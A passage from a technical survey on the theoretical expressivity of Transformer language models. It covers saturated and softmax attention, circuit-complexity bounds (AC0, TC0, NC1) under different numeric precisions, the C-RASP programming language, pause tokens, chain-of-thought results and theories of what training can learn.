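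To measure how close trained models were to saturation, they ran four of them on 100 sentences and compared each model's internal vectors with those of a copy whose parameters were all multiplied by 1,000. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. In the last layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, 0.65 for RoBERTa, and lower still for BERT. Untrained networks scored about 0, except for T5, so training does not account for all of T5's similarity. The small models, with 38 million parameters, reached 1.00.

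In the small models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, most heads attended to either about one position or about 41, the average number available. These two groups match the extreme cases of saturated attention, m = 1 and m = n, which are the only cases Merrill and colleagues need for their constructions. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) had already reported broad heads in BERT, mostly in its lower layers, that gave no single word more than about 10% of their weight.

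The evidence that heads keep moving towards the limit is weaker. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) shows that gradient descent can drive the parameters of small attention models to infinity, so that in the limit the head selects one token per input. T5's parameter norm seems to have grown simply because each update was nearly perpendicular to the parameter vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths then added up, and steps of roughly constant size made the norm grow like √t. This growth depends on the training settings and can happen even if sharper attention doesn't fit the data better.

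One of these settings is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. In short runs, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the norm stopped growing once the decay coefficient passed a threshold between 0.001 and 0.01, though they still thought growth was probable at 0.01, a common default. Developers now often use larger coefficients. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used 0.1 to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The query and key matrices, which produce the attention scores, stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens.

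Attention may also stop sharpening early. *$S^3$* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, tracks the entropy of attention weights (a measure of how widely they spread) as the language model Pythia-1.4B trains. The entire drop in entropy came in roughly the first 2% of training steps.

When scores do keep growing, developers treat it as a fault. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) describes how growing scores concentrate a head's weights on single positions, after which training fails. *Motif 3* (2026) therefore shrinks a head's query and key matrices whenever its largest score exceeds 100. Heads can still be almost saturated under this limit, since even with a million positions the largest score only needs to exceed the others by 18.4.

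Others normalise the queries and keys, which limits the scores more directly. The scores may still grow for a while if the network can learn a scale factor. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the largest score rose slowly and then levelled off. OPEN-1B and Google's Gemma 3 have no such factor. Without one, multiplying the query and key matrices by 1,000 leaves the scores unchanged, so growing parameters cannot saturate the attention. With the usual division by √d, every score in OPEN-1B's 128-dimensional heads lies between −11.3 and 11.3.

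Veličković and colleagues measured attention scores in two earlier Gemma models on a file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap between a head's highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model. With a gap of 5.7, a head can give any one of 4,000 tokens at most about 7% of its weight, though it could still approximate an average over many tied positions. The largest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, so a few heads had enough range to focus on one token. Veličković and colleagues suggest that gaps stay small because the training signal fades once the weights are sharp enough. They also warn that making a trained head fully sharp can lower its accuracy, because the wrong position sometimes has the highest score.

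Saturated attention seems to be a fair approximation of some heads on inputs of ordinary length. The claim that training converges to saturated attention has not held up well for current models, partly because developers work to prevent this. Extending a bound on saturated Transformers to softmax attention therefore requires a separate proof.

### Four results, by kind of attention and kind of number

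Merrill and colleagues use a general model much like Hao and colleagues' GUHAT. Positions hold numbers, and any function may compute the embeddings, scores and feedforward steps as long as it is size-preserving, meaning that its output has at most a constant factor more bits than its input. Squaring a number is size-preserving because it only doubles the number of bits. Writing the number k as a row of k ones is not, because the output is exponentially longer than the input. They prove that ordinary feedforward steps are size-preserving, even with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread.

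Together with Hao and colleagues' theorem, this gives four results:

| | Floats | Rational numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention | Only languages in AC0 | Only languages in AC0 |
| Saturated attention | Only languages in TC0 | Every language |

The kind of number makes no difference to unique hard attention, because each head copies one value without adding. A saturated head can add as many as n values, and the sum can take many more bits to write than any of them.

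Here, "float" means a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/8, and it may have any number of bits. Since a position's index takes about log₂ n bits, the network's floats also need a number of bits proportional to log n.

Computer hardware uses floats with a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, and rounds every result to fit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, 256 + 1 gives 256. Donaghy and colleagues explain that because of this rounding, the result of a long sum depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. The floats in the proof add exactly, in any order. They can have more bits when the input is longer, but they need more bits than hardware floats to represent very large and very small numbers. Hardware stores 2¹⁰⁰ in a few bits by storing its exponent, while a float in the proof needs all 101 binary digits.

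### Why rational numbers allow every language

For rational numbers, Merrill and colleagues built a network with one layer and one head that can recognise any language at all. Its embedding turns a 1 at position i into the fraction 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th prime number, and turns a 0 into 0. The head gives every position the same score and so combines all the fractions. For the string 1011, the sum is

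1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 59/70.

Since 70 = 2 × 5 × 7, the 1s must be at positions 1, 3 and 4. The sum is always in lowest terms, so the feedforward step can recover the whole string by factoring the denominator. It then outputs 1 if the string belongs to the language. The feedforward step can use any rule, even one that no computer program could carry out.

Every function in this network is size-preserving. The index 1,000 takes 10 bits and the 1,000th prime, 7,919, takes 13, while the feedforward step outputs a single bit. Only the sum is long, since its denominator for a string of a thousand 1s is the product of the first thousand primes, which has more than 11,000 bits.

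The published proof treats the head's output as a sum, but a saturated head returns an average. For the string 0010, the average is 1/20. Since 20 = 2 × 2 × 5, the feedforward step would correctly find a 1 at position 3 but wrongly find another at position 1. This is easy to fix with a second head that reads n from the last position, as in another construction in the paper. The feedforward step can then multiply the average by n before factoring.

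Merrill and colleagues consider it unnatural for a network to pack the whole string into one position. *On the Power of Saturated Transformers* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the same work, gives two objections. Such a network needs a number with about as many bits as the string has symbols. Its embedding and feedforward functions could also be solving very hard problems, whereas a real feedforward step does the same small amount of arithmetic however long the input is.

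Using floats rules out the prime trick, because 1/3 is not a float, but the size-preserving condition is still necessary. Without it, the embedding could turn a 1 at position i into 2^(i−1), which has i bits, and the sum would encode the whole string in binary. For example, 1011 would become 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. The paper proves that if the embedding may take time proportional to n, the network can recognise exactly the languages that its other functions have enough time to decide.

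### MAJORITY with a single head

The proof that saturated attention goes beyond AC0 uses a network with only one layer and one head. The embedding turns a 0 into the vector (1, 0) and a 1 into (0, 1). If all query and key parameters are 0, every score is 0 and the head averages over the whole string. For 11010 it returns (2/5, 3/5), the fractions of 0s and 1s. The network accepts if the second number is larger, as it is here.

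This also works in a standard Transformer. The layer that combines the heads can compute the pair (fraction of 1s minus fraction of 0s, 0), and layer normalisation then rescales it. For 501 ones among 1,000 bits, the pair is (0.002, 0), which becomes (1, −1). A string with more 0s than 1s gives (−1, 1). The rescaled values are the same however narrow the difference is, so the final classifier's input does not weaken as strings get longer. Softmax does not have to be taken to a limit here, because it gives equal scores exactly equal weights.

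In Merrill and colleagues' model, PARITY is no harder than MAJORITY. The feedforward step can compute the number of 1s from the fraction of 1s and the length n, then check whether it is even, because this step can be any size-preserving function in their model. A real feedforward step of fixed size cannot do this at every length. Its output is piecewise linear with a fixed number of pieces, but the answer to PARITY changes each time the count goes up by one. The TC0 bound applies to the more powerful model, so it cannot explain why trained Transformers learn MAJORITY and struggle with PARITY.

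### Why averages of short floats stay short

Hao and colleagues' proof fails for averaging heads because the averages over different subsets of positions can all differ. If the numbers being averaged have few bits, however, many subsets must have the same sum. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, but every subset's sum is between 0 and 500,500 and fits in 19 bits.

The same argument works for floats. Suppose the numerators and denominators of n floats are at most B. Since all the denominators are powers of two, the largest one can serve as the common denominator. With this denominator, each numerator is at most B², so their sum is at most n·B². If B = n^c for some constant c, the sum is at most n^(2c+1), which takes only O(log n) bits. For general fractions, the common denominator can be as large as the product of all n denominators, as it is in the prime construction.

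The embedding maps a symbol and an index to values of O(log n) bits. Sums, counts and averages of such values also take O(log n) bits, and so does the output of the feedforward step, because that step is size-preserving. Each layer multiplies the number of bits by at most a constant, and the number of layers is fixed, so every value in the network takes O(log n) bits.

### The circuit for a saturated head

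The lookup circuits from Hao and colleagues' proof can therefore compute every embedding, score and feedforward step here as well. What remains is attention. For each position i and each head, the circuit does the following:

1. As in Hao and colleagues' circuit, it finds the highest score and keeps only the values at the winning positions. Ties no longer need breaking, so several positions can win.
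2. Threshold gates add up the values that remain and count the winning positions.
3. A division circuit divides the sum by the count.

Only step 2 goes beyond AC0. TC0 circuits can add n numbers of any polynomial length, but for short numbers there is a simple method. Write each number in binary, and give the bit worth 1 one wire, the bit worth 2 two identical wires, the bit worth 4 four, and so on. A number is then equal to the count of its wires that carry a 1. For example, 3, 1 and 2 become

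111, 001 and 110,

which contain six 1s altogether. Threshold gates check whether the total is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 9. As in the circuit for PARITY, a few more layers of gates find the exact total and write it in binary. A number with c·log₂ n bits needs fewer than n^c wires, so the circuit has polynomial size and its depth does not depend on n. Before this step, the circuit gives all floats the same denominator. It can add positive and negative numbers separately.

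Step 3 uses a crude rule for division. It multiplies by the inverse of the divisor, truncated to as many binary places as the divisor has binary digits. Taken literally, this rule replaces division by 5 (101 in binary) with multiplication by 1/8. The theorem does not depend on this rule. The sum and the count together have O(log n) bits, so a lookup circuit can compute their quotient to any precision of O(log n) bits.

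Each Transformer layer thus becomes a constant-depth block of circuits. With a fixed number of layers, the whole network becomes a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, so it recognises only languages in TC0.

In the early version of the paper, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved a weaker bound. Their circuits computed the highest score and the sum by combining values in pairs, which takes depth proportional to log n. This placed saturated Transformers in AC1, the class for circuits of that depth whose AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. AC1 contains NC1 and therefore TC0. All values are short in both versions, but the later one reaches TC0 because it uses threshold gates, which can process n inputs at once.

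The circuits may be non-uniform, because the model allows any rule for embedding positions. Merrill and colleagues left open whether uniform circuits would be enough for ordinary Transformers.

### Where softmax blocks the proof

The argument fails for softmax because exponentials are not size-preserving. A score of 1,000 takes 10 bits to write, but the whole-number part of e¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,443. A softmax head adds n such exponentials, almost none of which can be represented exactly as floats. Without a bound on the length of these numbers, the lookup circuits for the feedforward step could become exponentially large.

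Merrill and colleagues left open how saturated attention compares with softmax attention. According to *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal later extended the TC0 bound to softmax attention with O(log n)-bit numbers, and to uniform circuits.

### What networks trained on MAJORITY learned

Merrill and colleagues also used their experiment with three position encodings to test whether training produces a solution like the one-head construction. The lengths of the training strings followed a binomial distribution with a mean of 50, so nearly all had between 35 and 65 bits.

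The networks learned the task, and Merrill and colleagues concluded that the limits of hard attention do not apply to practical Transformers. But even the longest test strings are too short to prove that any network recognises MAJORITY exactly.

All three kinds of network can express the same perfect solution, because a network can ignore its position vectors. On longer strings, however, the network without position information did best and the one with sine-and-cosine encodings did worst, for reasons the experiment did not test.

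Without position information, the head gives every 1 the same weight and every 0 the same weight. Its output then depends only on the fraction of 1s, apart from the effect of any special marker symbol, which fades as the string grows. A network that learns the right cut-off on 50-bit strings can therefore use it on 250-bit strings. Learned position vectors remain random for positions beyond the longest training string, because training never adjusts them. Sine-and-cosine encodings exist for every position, but later positions have combinations of values that the network has not seen. If the network has learned to rely on position, its behaviour at those positions is unpredictable. Yao and colleagues had already found that the choice of position encoding strongly affects how well Transformers generalise to longer strings of brackets.

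## How the bounds change with precision, softmax, depth and chain of thought

The TC0 proof for saturated attention does not extend to softmax because exact exponentials take too many bits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, avoid this problem by assuming logarithmic precision, which means that every value in the network, including each exponentiated score and each sum, is rounded to fit in O(log n) bits. The TC0 bound then holds for softmax and for any other way of scoring pairs of positions.

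### Softmax with logarithmic precision

Rounding lets a computer store large numbers in few bits. For example, it can store e¹⁰⁰⁰ as roughly 1.62 × 2¹⁴⁴², using a few bits for the 1.62 and 11 for the exponent. But rounding also drops small terms from sums, so 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 becomes 2¹⁰⁰, as it would on real hardware.

Because all values are short, lookup circuits can again do most of the work. For position i and one head, the circuit does the following:

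1. For every position j, it looks up the exponentiated score of j (depth 3).
2. Threshold gates add these n numbers to give the divisor.
3. For every j, it looks up j's value multiplied by its score and divided by the divisor (depth 3).
4. Threshold gates add the n results.

A final lookup combines the heads and applies the feedforward step. If a is the number of gate levels needed to add n numbers, one Transformer layer takes 9 + 2a levels, and d layers take (9 + 2a)d, plus 3 for the embeddings. None of these numbers depends on n.

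Merrill and colleagues' circuits for saturated attention could be non-uniform, which makes their bound hard to compare with classes of ordinary algorithms. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also proved that a Turing machine with O(log n) memory can write out the circuit for each n. The lookup tables are the difficult part, since they have polynomially many entries. The machine counts through the possible inputs in binary, which needs only O(log n) bits of memory, and computes each entry in turn. This works if the network's own functions can be computed in O(log n) memory, as ordinary feedforward steps can.

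Strobl (2023), in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, extended the result to a uniform bound for saturated attention by replacing the softmax part of the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, tightened the uniformity condition. For their circuits, a program can answer any question about the wiring, such as whether one gate feeds another, in O(log n) time.

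### More precision does not help much

Chiang (2024) showed in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that saturated Transformers with rational weights and no layer normalisation stay in uniform TC0 even if they never round. Each head sums as many as n fractions, whose common denominator can have n times as many bits as a single denominator, so each layer can multiply the number of bits by about n. With 1,000 symbols, two layers and 10-bit embeddings, numbers can reach about ten million bits. The length is still polynomial in n, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of polynomial length.

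Chiang's result is consistent with the one-head network of Merrill and colleagues, which recognises any language by adding fractions such as 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7, because the two results assume different feedforward steps. Merrill and colleagues allow any function that keeps its output short, including one that factors the denominator and then looks up the answer. Chiang allows only the arithmetic of a real network, which can also encode the whole string in one fraction but cannot decode it by factoring.

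Softmax Transformers stay in uniform TC0 with polynomially many bits of precision. To compute eˣ, Chiang writes x as a multiple of ln 2 plus a small remainder, so that eˣ becomes a power of two times an exponential that a short series approximates well. Adding n such numbers is harder, because their exponents can be so far apart that aligning them all would take exponentially many bits. The circuit therefore sorts the numbers into blocks of similar size and adds each block exactly. The largest block total almost always determines the rounded answer. If that total lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, the sign of the next largest total determines which way to round.

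Chiang also shows that softmax networks that compute with exact real numbers remain in TC0 if, for some constant c, their final output stays at least 2^(−n^c) away from the cut-off between accepting and rejecting.

### What the uniform bound rules out

Uniform TC0 lies inside P, the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time. Unless the two classes are equal, no log-precision Transformer can decide in one pass whether an arbitrary grammar, given as part of the input, generates a given string. This is one of the hardest problems in P. Chiang's example is closer to the everyday work of a language model. Consider formulas such as

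(0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1).

A Transformer can check that the brackets in a Boolean formula match, which is essentially the DYCK problem. But deciding whether the formula is true is among the hardest problems in NC1, so a Transformer can do it for formulas of every length only if TC0 equals NC1.

Uniformity also yields an impossibility result that needs no such assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal note that Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent if a program can answer questions about the circuits in logarithmic time. The tightened bound in their paper puts softmax Transformers with log precision in this class, provided that their position embeddings can also be computed in logarithmic time. No such Transformer can therefore compute the permanent of matrices of every size in one pass. The proof of the earlier, non-uniform bound could not have given this result.

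Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that Transformers fall inside TC0 because their designers made them highly parallel, which lets developers train them at great scale. Any equally parallel architecture would then face similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also suggest, without evidence, that the limits might help by narrowing what training has to search through.

I think the tradeoff is persuasive for a single pass.

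 It applies less clearly to a language model in use, which trains in parallel but generates its tokens one after another.

### Fixed precision

Hardware uses numbers of fixed length, however long the input is. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied numbers with a fixed number p of bits on each side of the binary point. A result that is too large becomes the largest available number. A head adds its terms from left to right and rounds after every addition. Under these rules, softmax Transformers recognise only languages in AC0, even if the length of their vectors grows with log n.

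The heads can no longer count because their running totals are capped. With p = 2, the largest number is 3.75, so a head that adds four 1s and a head that adds 400 reach the same total. Rounding and capping also preserve order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both. Repeating a block of numbers therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing. The total can't keep alternating, which computing PARITY requires. This result depends on the cap. If numbers that grew too large wrapped around instead, as ordinary integers do on most chips, a total could alternate between two values and so compute PARITY.

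Whether the model can recognise MAJORITY also depends on the rounding rule. Most other theorists let a head add its terms exactly and round only the result. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites a construction by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang in which every number has fixed precision except the sums inside attention. This construction can recognise MAJORITY, which is outside AC0. The AC0 bound that Kolaitis and Sengupta list for constant precision therefore requires that the network round after each addition.

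Even with exact sums, fixed precision keeps Transformers from recognising everything in TC0. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, by Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, proves that fixed-precision encoders cannot recognise the strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s. The theorem covers sine-and-cosine position embeddings with rational frequencies, which repeat after a fixed number of positions. If they repeat every two positions, 0011 and 1001 both have one 0 and one 1 at the odd positions and the same at the even positions. Without masking, each head receives the same collection of vectors for both strings, so the network must give the same answer.

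This language is in AC0 because it contains at most one string of each length, which a single AND gate can check for. A unique hard attention network with suitable position embeddings also recognises it. What these networks recognise therefore depends heavily on the embeddings, which fixed precision also restricts. Li and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* that fixed-length numbers cannot represent many of the special position embeddings used in earlier constructions.

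### Which assumption fits a deployed model

A model with 16-bit numbers has fixed precision, but its context is also finite, so what matters is whether it has enough bits for the inputs it gets. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits. A 128-dimensional vector of 16-bit numbers has 2,048 bits, so a position can store its own index and pointers to several others. It still cannot store a long input in full, and Merrill and Sabharwal want logarithmic precision to capture this restriction.

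Short numbers cause more trouble in sums. If a head added 1s in bfloat16 and rounded each time, its total would stop growing at 256, much as in London and Kanade's model. But chips commonly multiply in 16 bits and add the results in 32, and a 32-bit float can hold an exact count up to about 16.8 million. For contexts of up to a million tokens, logarithmic precision therefore better describes what a head can count. London and Kanade's assumption fits better when developers compress a model to very short numbers and use them for sums too.

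### C-RASP: programs that compile into Transformers

The bounds so far limit what Transformers can do. C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, gives a systematic way to prove by construction that a Transformer can solve a task. Every C-RASP program compiles into a masked softmax Transformer.

A C-RASP program computes true/false values and whole numbers at each position. Position i can get information from other positions only by counting how many positions, up to and including i, satisfy some condition. Within a position, the program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not".

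The following program, based on Yang and Chiang's, recognises DYCK-1:

```
opened(i) = number of j ≤ i that hold an opening bracket
closed(i) = number of j ≤ i that hold a closing bracket
bad(i)    = closed(i) > opened(i)
errors(i) = number of j ≤ i where bad(j) is true
accept(i) = opened(i) equals closed(i), and errors(i) is 0
```

The answer is the value of accept at the last position. On the string)( the program computes:

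| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| opened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad | no | no | yes | no |
| errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | yes | no | no |

The input has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because the closing bracket at position 3 has no earlier opening bracket to match.

A count compiles to an attention head whose query and key matrices are zero, as in the one-head network for MAJORITY. At position i, the head returns the fraction of the first i positions that meet the condition. Two such fractions at the same position have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the counts. The program above counts over the results of earlier counts once, so it needs two layers of attention.

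C-RASP cannot express DYCK-2, the language of well-nested strings with two kinds of brackets. Suppose a program uses ten counts and reads 1,000 opening brackets. Each count is between 0 and 1,000, so there are at most 1,001¹⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of counts. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible sequences of opening brackets, so two of them must produce identical counts. If we then add the closing brackets that match one of these sequences to both, the program gives the same answer for both strings, though only one is well nested. DYCK-1 avoids this problem because it has only one kind of bracket, so the program only needs to track how many are open.

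PARITY is also outside C-RASP, but MAJORITY is in it. C-RASP therefore separates the two languages as training does, while AC0 and TC0 do not. This is partly why researchers have also based a theory of length generalisation on C-RASP.

### The exponential cost of counting

Yang and Chiang also proved a converse, that C-RASP can simulate every fixed-precision, masked softmax Transformer without position embeddings. Since C-RASP programs compile into heads that average evenly, a Transformer seems able to do without queries and keys if it is made much larger. The simulation is so large because it keeps a separate set of counts for every possible query vector. Altabaa and colleagues proved that this increase in size is unavoidable for some tasks.

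Their task is a lookup in a small database. Each key is a list of m numbers, each +1 or −1, so there are L = 2^m keys. The input lists every key once with a value of +1 or −1 and ends with one of the keys as a query. The model must return the value stored with that key.

When a C-RASP program reaches the query, its counts are all it has kept of the database. With s counts, each between 0 and L, it can be in at most (L + 1)^s different states. There are 2^L ways to fill in the values, and any two differ in the answer to some query, so each needs its own state. The number of counts must therefore be at least L / log₂(L + 1), which is 103 for m = 10 and 52,429 for m = 20. By a similar argument, a Transformer with D layers, p-bit numbers and heads that all average evenly needs a width of at least 2^m / (D(p + m)).

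One softmax head solves the task with vectors of length m + 2 (12 for m = 10 and 22 for m = 20). The head scores each position by the dot product of its key with the query, multiplied by ½ ln(3m), so each entry where a key differs from the query divides that key's weight by 3m. For m = 10, the matching key gets a weight of about 0.42, the query position gets the same weight but contributes a value of 0, and the other 1,023 keys share the remaining 0.16. The output has the right sign even if all 1,023 hold the opposite value.

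C-RASP and fixed-precision softmax Transformers recognise the same languages, but a small softmax head can correspond to a very large C-RASP program. So if a task involves looking something up by content, the lack of a short C-RASP program for it is poor evidence that the task is hard for Transformers.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained networks on the task, for m from 2 to 6. Softmax networks reached 100% accuracy every time, while networks with even averaging fell to about 55% at m = 6, close to guessing. The theorem does not explain this failure, because at m = 6, with four layers and 16-bit numbers, the minimum width it gives is less than 1, and the larger networks had a width of 256. Sixty-four counts would have fitted easily, so difficulty in training is the more likely cause.

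### Padding tokens: reaching the ceiling

It remains open whether ordinary log-precision Transformers can recognise every language in TC0, and most researchers suspect that they cannot. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that they can if the input includes a suitable threshold circuit, written as a string, along with the input bits. They constructed a Transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any such circuit of depth d.

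London and Kanade represent the circuit with padding instead of including it in the input. They append meaningless "pause tokens" to the string, one for each gate and one for each wire, and use the position embeddings to specify where each wire starts and ends. Two Transformer layers then compute one level of the circuit. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate or input bit where the wire starts. In the second, each gate token adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the feedforward step applies the gate's threshold.

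The circuit for PARITY on four bits has ten gates and 25 wires in five levels, so it needs 35 pause tokens and ten layers. For 50 bits, the same design has 102 gates and 2,601 wires, so it needs 2,703 pause tokens but still ten layers.

With polynomially many pause tokens, log-precision Transformers recognise exactly the languages in TC0, and fixed-precision ones exactly those in AC0. Without pause tokens, fixed-precision Transformers recognise strictly less than AC0, because a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can reproduce their computation over n positions, and AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits. London and Kanade's result for uniform families is weaker: it compares networks of the same depth and allows those with pause tokens to use slightly more than polynomially many.

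Padding widens the computation without adding steps, so it cannot take a Transformer out of TC0. It cannot fully replace layers either. London and Kanade proved that for every depth there is some greater depth at which Transformers recognise more languages, even if the networks at both depths have polynomial padding.

### More layers for longer inputs

The TC0 bound assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as inputs get longer. If the number of layers grows in proportion to log n, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction gives a threshold circuit whose depth also grows like log n, and such circuits can solve every problem in NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal published work on this case in 2025. A simple doubling scheme shows what the extra layers can do.

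In the shuffling problem, for example, the task is to decide whether a list of rearrangements of five objects returns every object to its original place. In layer 1, each position reads the rearrangement just before its own and combines the two. In layer 2, it reads the result two positions back and so combines four rearrangements. In layer 3, it reads four positions back, and so on. Each combination is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 entries, whatever the length of the list. Ten layers can handle 1,024 rearrangements, and each further layer doubles the length of list the model can handle.

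Unless TC0 equals NC1, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers solves this problem at every length. With the doubling scheme and suitable position embeddings, however, 40 layers would be enough for a list of a trillion rearrangements, far longer than any current context. So when a problem allows doubling, the bound need not restrict a large model in practice. This does not show that training would find such a solution.

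### Chain of thought

A model that writes intermediate tokens can compute step by step. For PARITY, it can write the running answer after each bit. Given 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means the number of 1s so far is odd. Each token depends only on the previous one and the next input bit. The same method solves the shuffling problem if each of the 120 arrangements has its own token. The method takes n steps for both problems.

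Longer chains can simulate any algorithm. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how, following Merrill and Sabharwal's 2024 work. Each token records one step of a Turing machine: its state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along its tape. The model has no tape, so before each step it has to work out which symbol is on the machine's current square. It adds up the past moves to find that square, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written in that step. For example, if the machine starts on the first square and moves right, right, left, it is now on the second square, where it last wrote in step 2.

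With polynomially many chain-of-thought steps and logarithmic precision, decoders with saturated attention recognise exactly the languages in P. With about n steps, they recognise only languages that an algorithm can decide in time proportional to n². With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate every Turing machine, as can softmax decoders with logarithmic precision.

A short chain of thought does not raise the complexity bounds. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in 2024 that with O(log n) steps, softmax decoders stay in TC0 under logarithmic precision and in AC0 under constant precision. A circuit can test every possible chain in parallel, because there are only polynomially many. If the model writes c·log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are n^(c·log₂ V) possible chains. For 1,024 input symbols and ten binary tokens, that is 1,024 chains. For each chain, the circuit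 checks whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point, and it then takes the answer from the only chain that passes.

The bound also holds for some models that do not write from left to right. Diffusion language models start with blank positions and fill them in over several rounds. *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that these models also stay in TC0 with O(log n) steps if they fill in blocks of constant size and never revise a token. Models that can rewrite tokens reach at least NC1 with a workspace of constant size. Zhou and colleagues attribute this extra power to rewriting, but they also allow these models polynomially many steps. With that many steps, a model that only appends tokens reaches all of P, although it needs a much longer text.

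A bound on one pass therefore limits how a model computes each token from the text before it, but not what the model can work out over many tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude decoders that read their own output. For instance, the claim that a language model cannot evaluate long formulas assumes that TC0 differs from NC1 and that the model answers after at most O(log n) tokens. It does not carry over to a model that reasons at length first, which is one reason why researchers test models with reasoning both on and off. The theorems about long chains prove that suitable weights exist, not that a trained model will write a correct chain.

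### The results side by side

| Assumptions (one pass unless stated) | Languages recognised | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention | Only languages in AC0 | Hao and colleagues |
| Saturated attention, floats of O(log n) bits | Only languages in TC0 | Merrill and colleagues |
| Softmax, O(log n) bits | Only languages in uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Saturated attention without rounding, or softmax with polynomially many bits; ordinary feedforward steps | Only languages in uniform TC0 | Chiang |
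| Softmax, fixed precision, rounding after each addition | Strictly fewer than AC0 | London and Kanade |
| The same, with polynomially many pause tokens | Exactly AC0 | London and Kanade |
| Softmax, O(log n) bits, polynomially many pause tokens | Exactly TC0 | London and Kanade |
| Softmax, fixed precision, exact sums, no masking, repeating position embeddings | Strictly fewer than uniform TC0 | *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* |
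| Softmax, fixed precision, exact sums, masking, no position embeddings | Exactly those of C-RASP, strictly fewer than TC0 | Yang and Chiang, as described by Altabaa and colleagues |
| Layers growing like log n, O(log n) bits | Only languages of threshold circuits whose depth grows like log n | Follows from Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax, O(log n) bits, O(log n) steps of chain of thought | Only languages in TC0 | Li, Liu and colleagues, as described by Kolaitis and Sengupta |
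| Saturated attention, O(log n) bits, polynomially many steps of chain of thought | Exactly P | Merrill and Sabharwal, as described by Kolaitis and Sengupta |

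## Proofs about learning: which expressible functions training can find

An upper bound on what Transformers can express also limits what they can learn, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. When a C-RASP program is compiled into a Transformer, the compiler chooses every weight. Training instead uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the error on a batch of examples. It may never come near the weights in the construction.

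Training does not find Chiang and Cholak's Transformer for PARITY, and small changes to one of its parameters greatly increase the loss. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven general theories of Transformers and counted only one, based on average sensitivity, as a theory of learning.

Other work on learning covers narrower questions, and most of it replaces real training with something easier to analyse:

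| Approach | How the theory treats training | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | Describes the loss around any solution, however training reached it | Encoders with a fixed number of layers |
| Statistical queries | The learner sees only averages over the data, much as gradient descent with large batches does | Any architecture |
| Covering numbers | The learner has already found small weights that fit the data | Transformers with a fixed number of layers |
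| Guess and check | The learner draws random weights until a network fits the data | Single-head Transformers |
| Idealised length generalisation | The learner finds the simplest network that is right on every short string | Decoders with a fixed number of layers |
| Training dynamics | Gradient descent itself, usually with unlimited data | One or two layers |

### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a yes/no function on a bit string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n. PARITY has average sensitivity n, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

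Flipping one bit of a five-bit string can change its MAJORITY only if the string has two or three 1s. There are ten strings of each kind. With two 1s, flipping any of the three 0s changes the answer, and with three 1s, flipping any of the 1s does. That makes 60 such flips over 32 strings, or 1.875 per string. This average, called the average sensitivity, grows roughly like 0.8√n for MAJORITY. On 101 bits it is about 8, compared with 101 for PARITY.

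A softmax head with fixed weights usually gives each of n positions about 1/n of its attention. In a Transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one bit therefore changes the output at other positions by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. This would explain why PARITY is hard, but it would also make it hard to return the first bit of the string, which Transformers learn easily.

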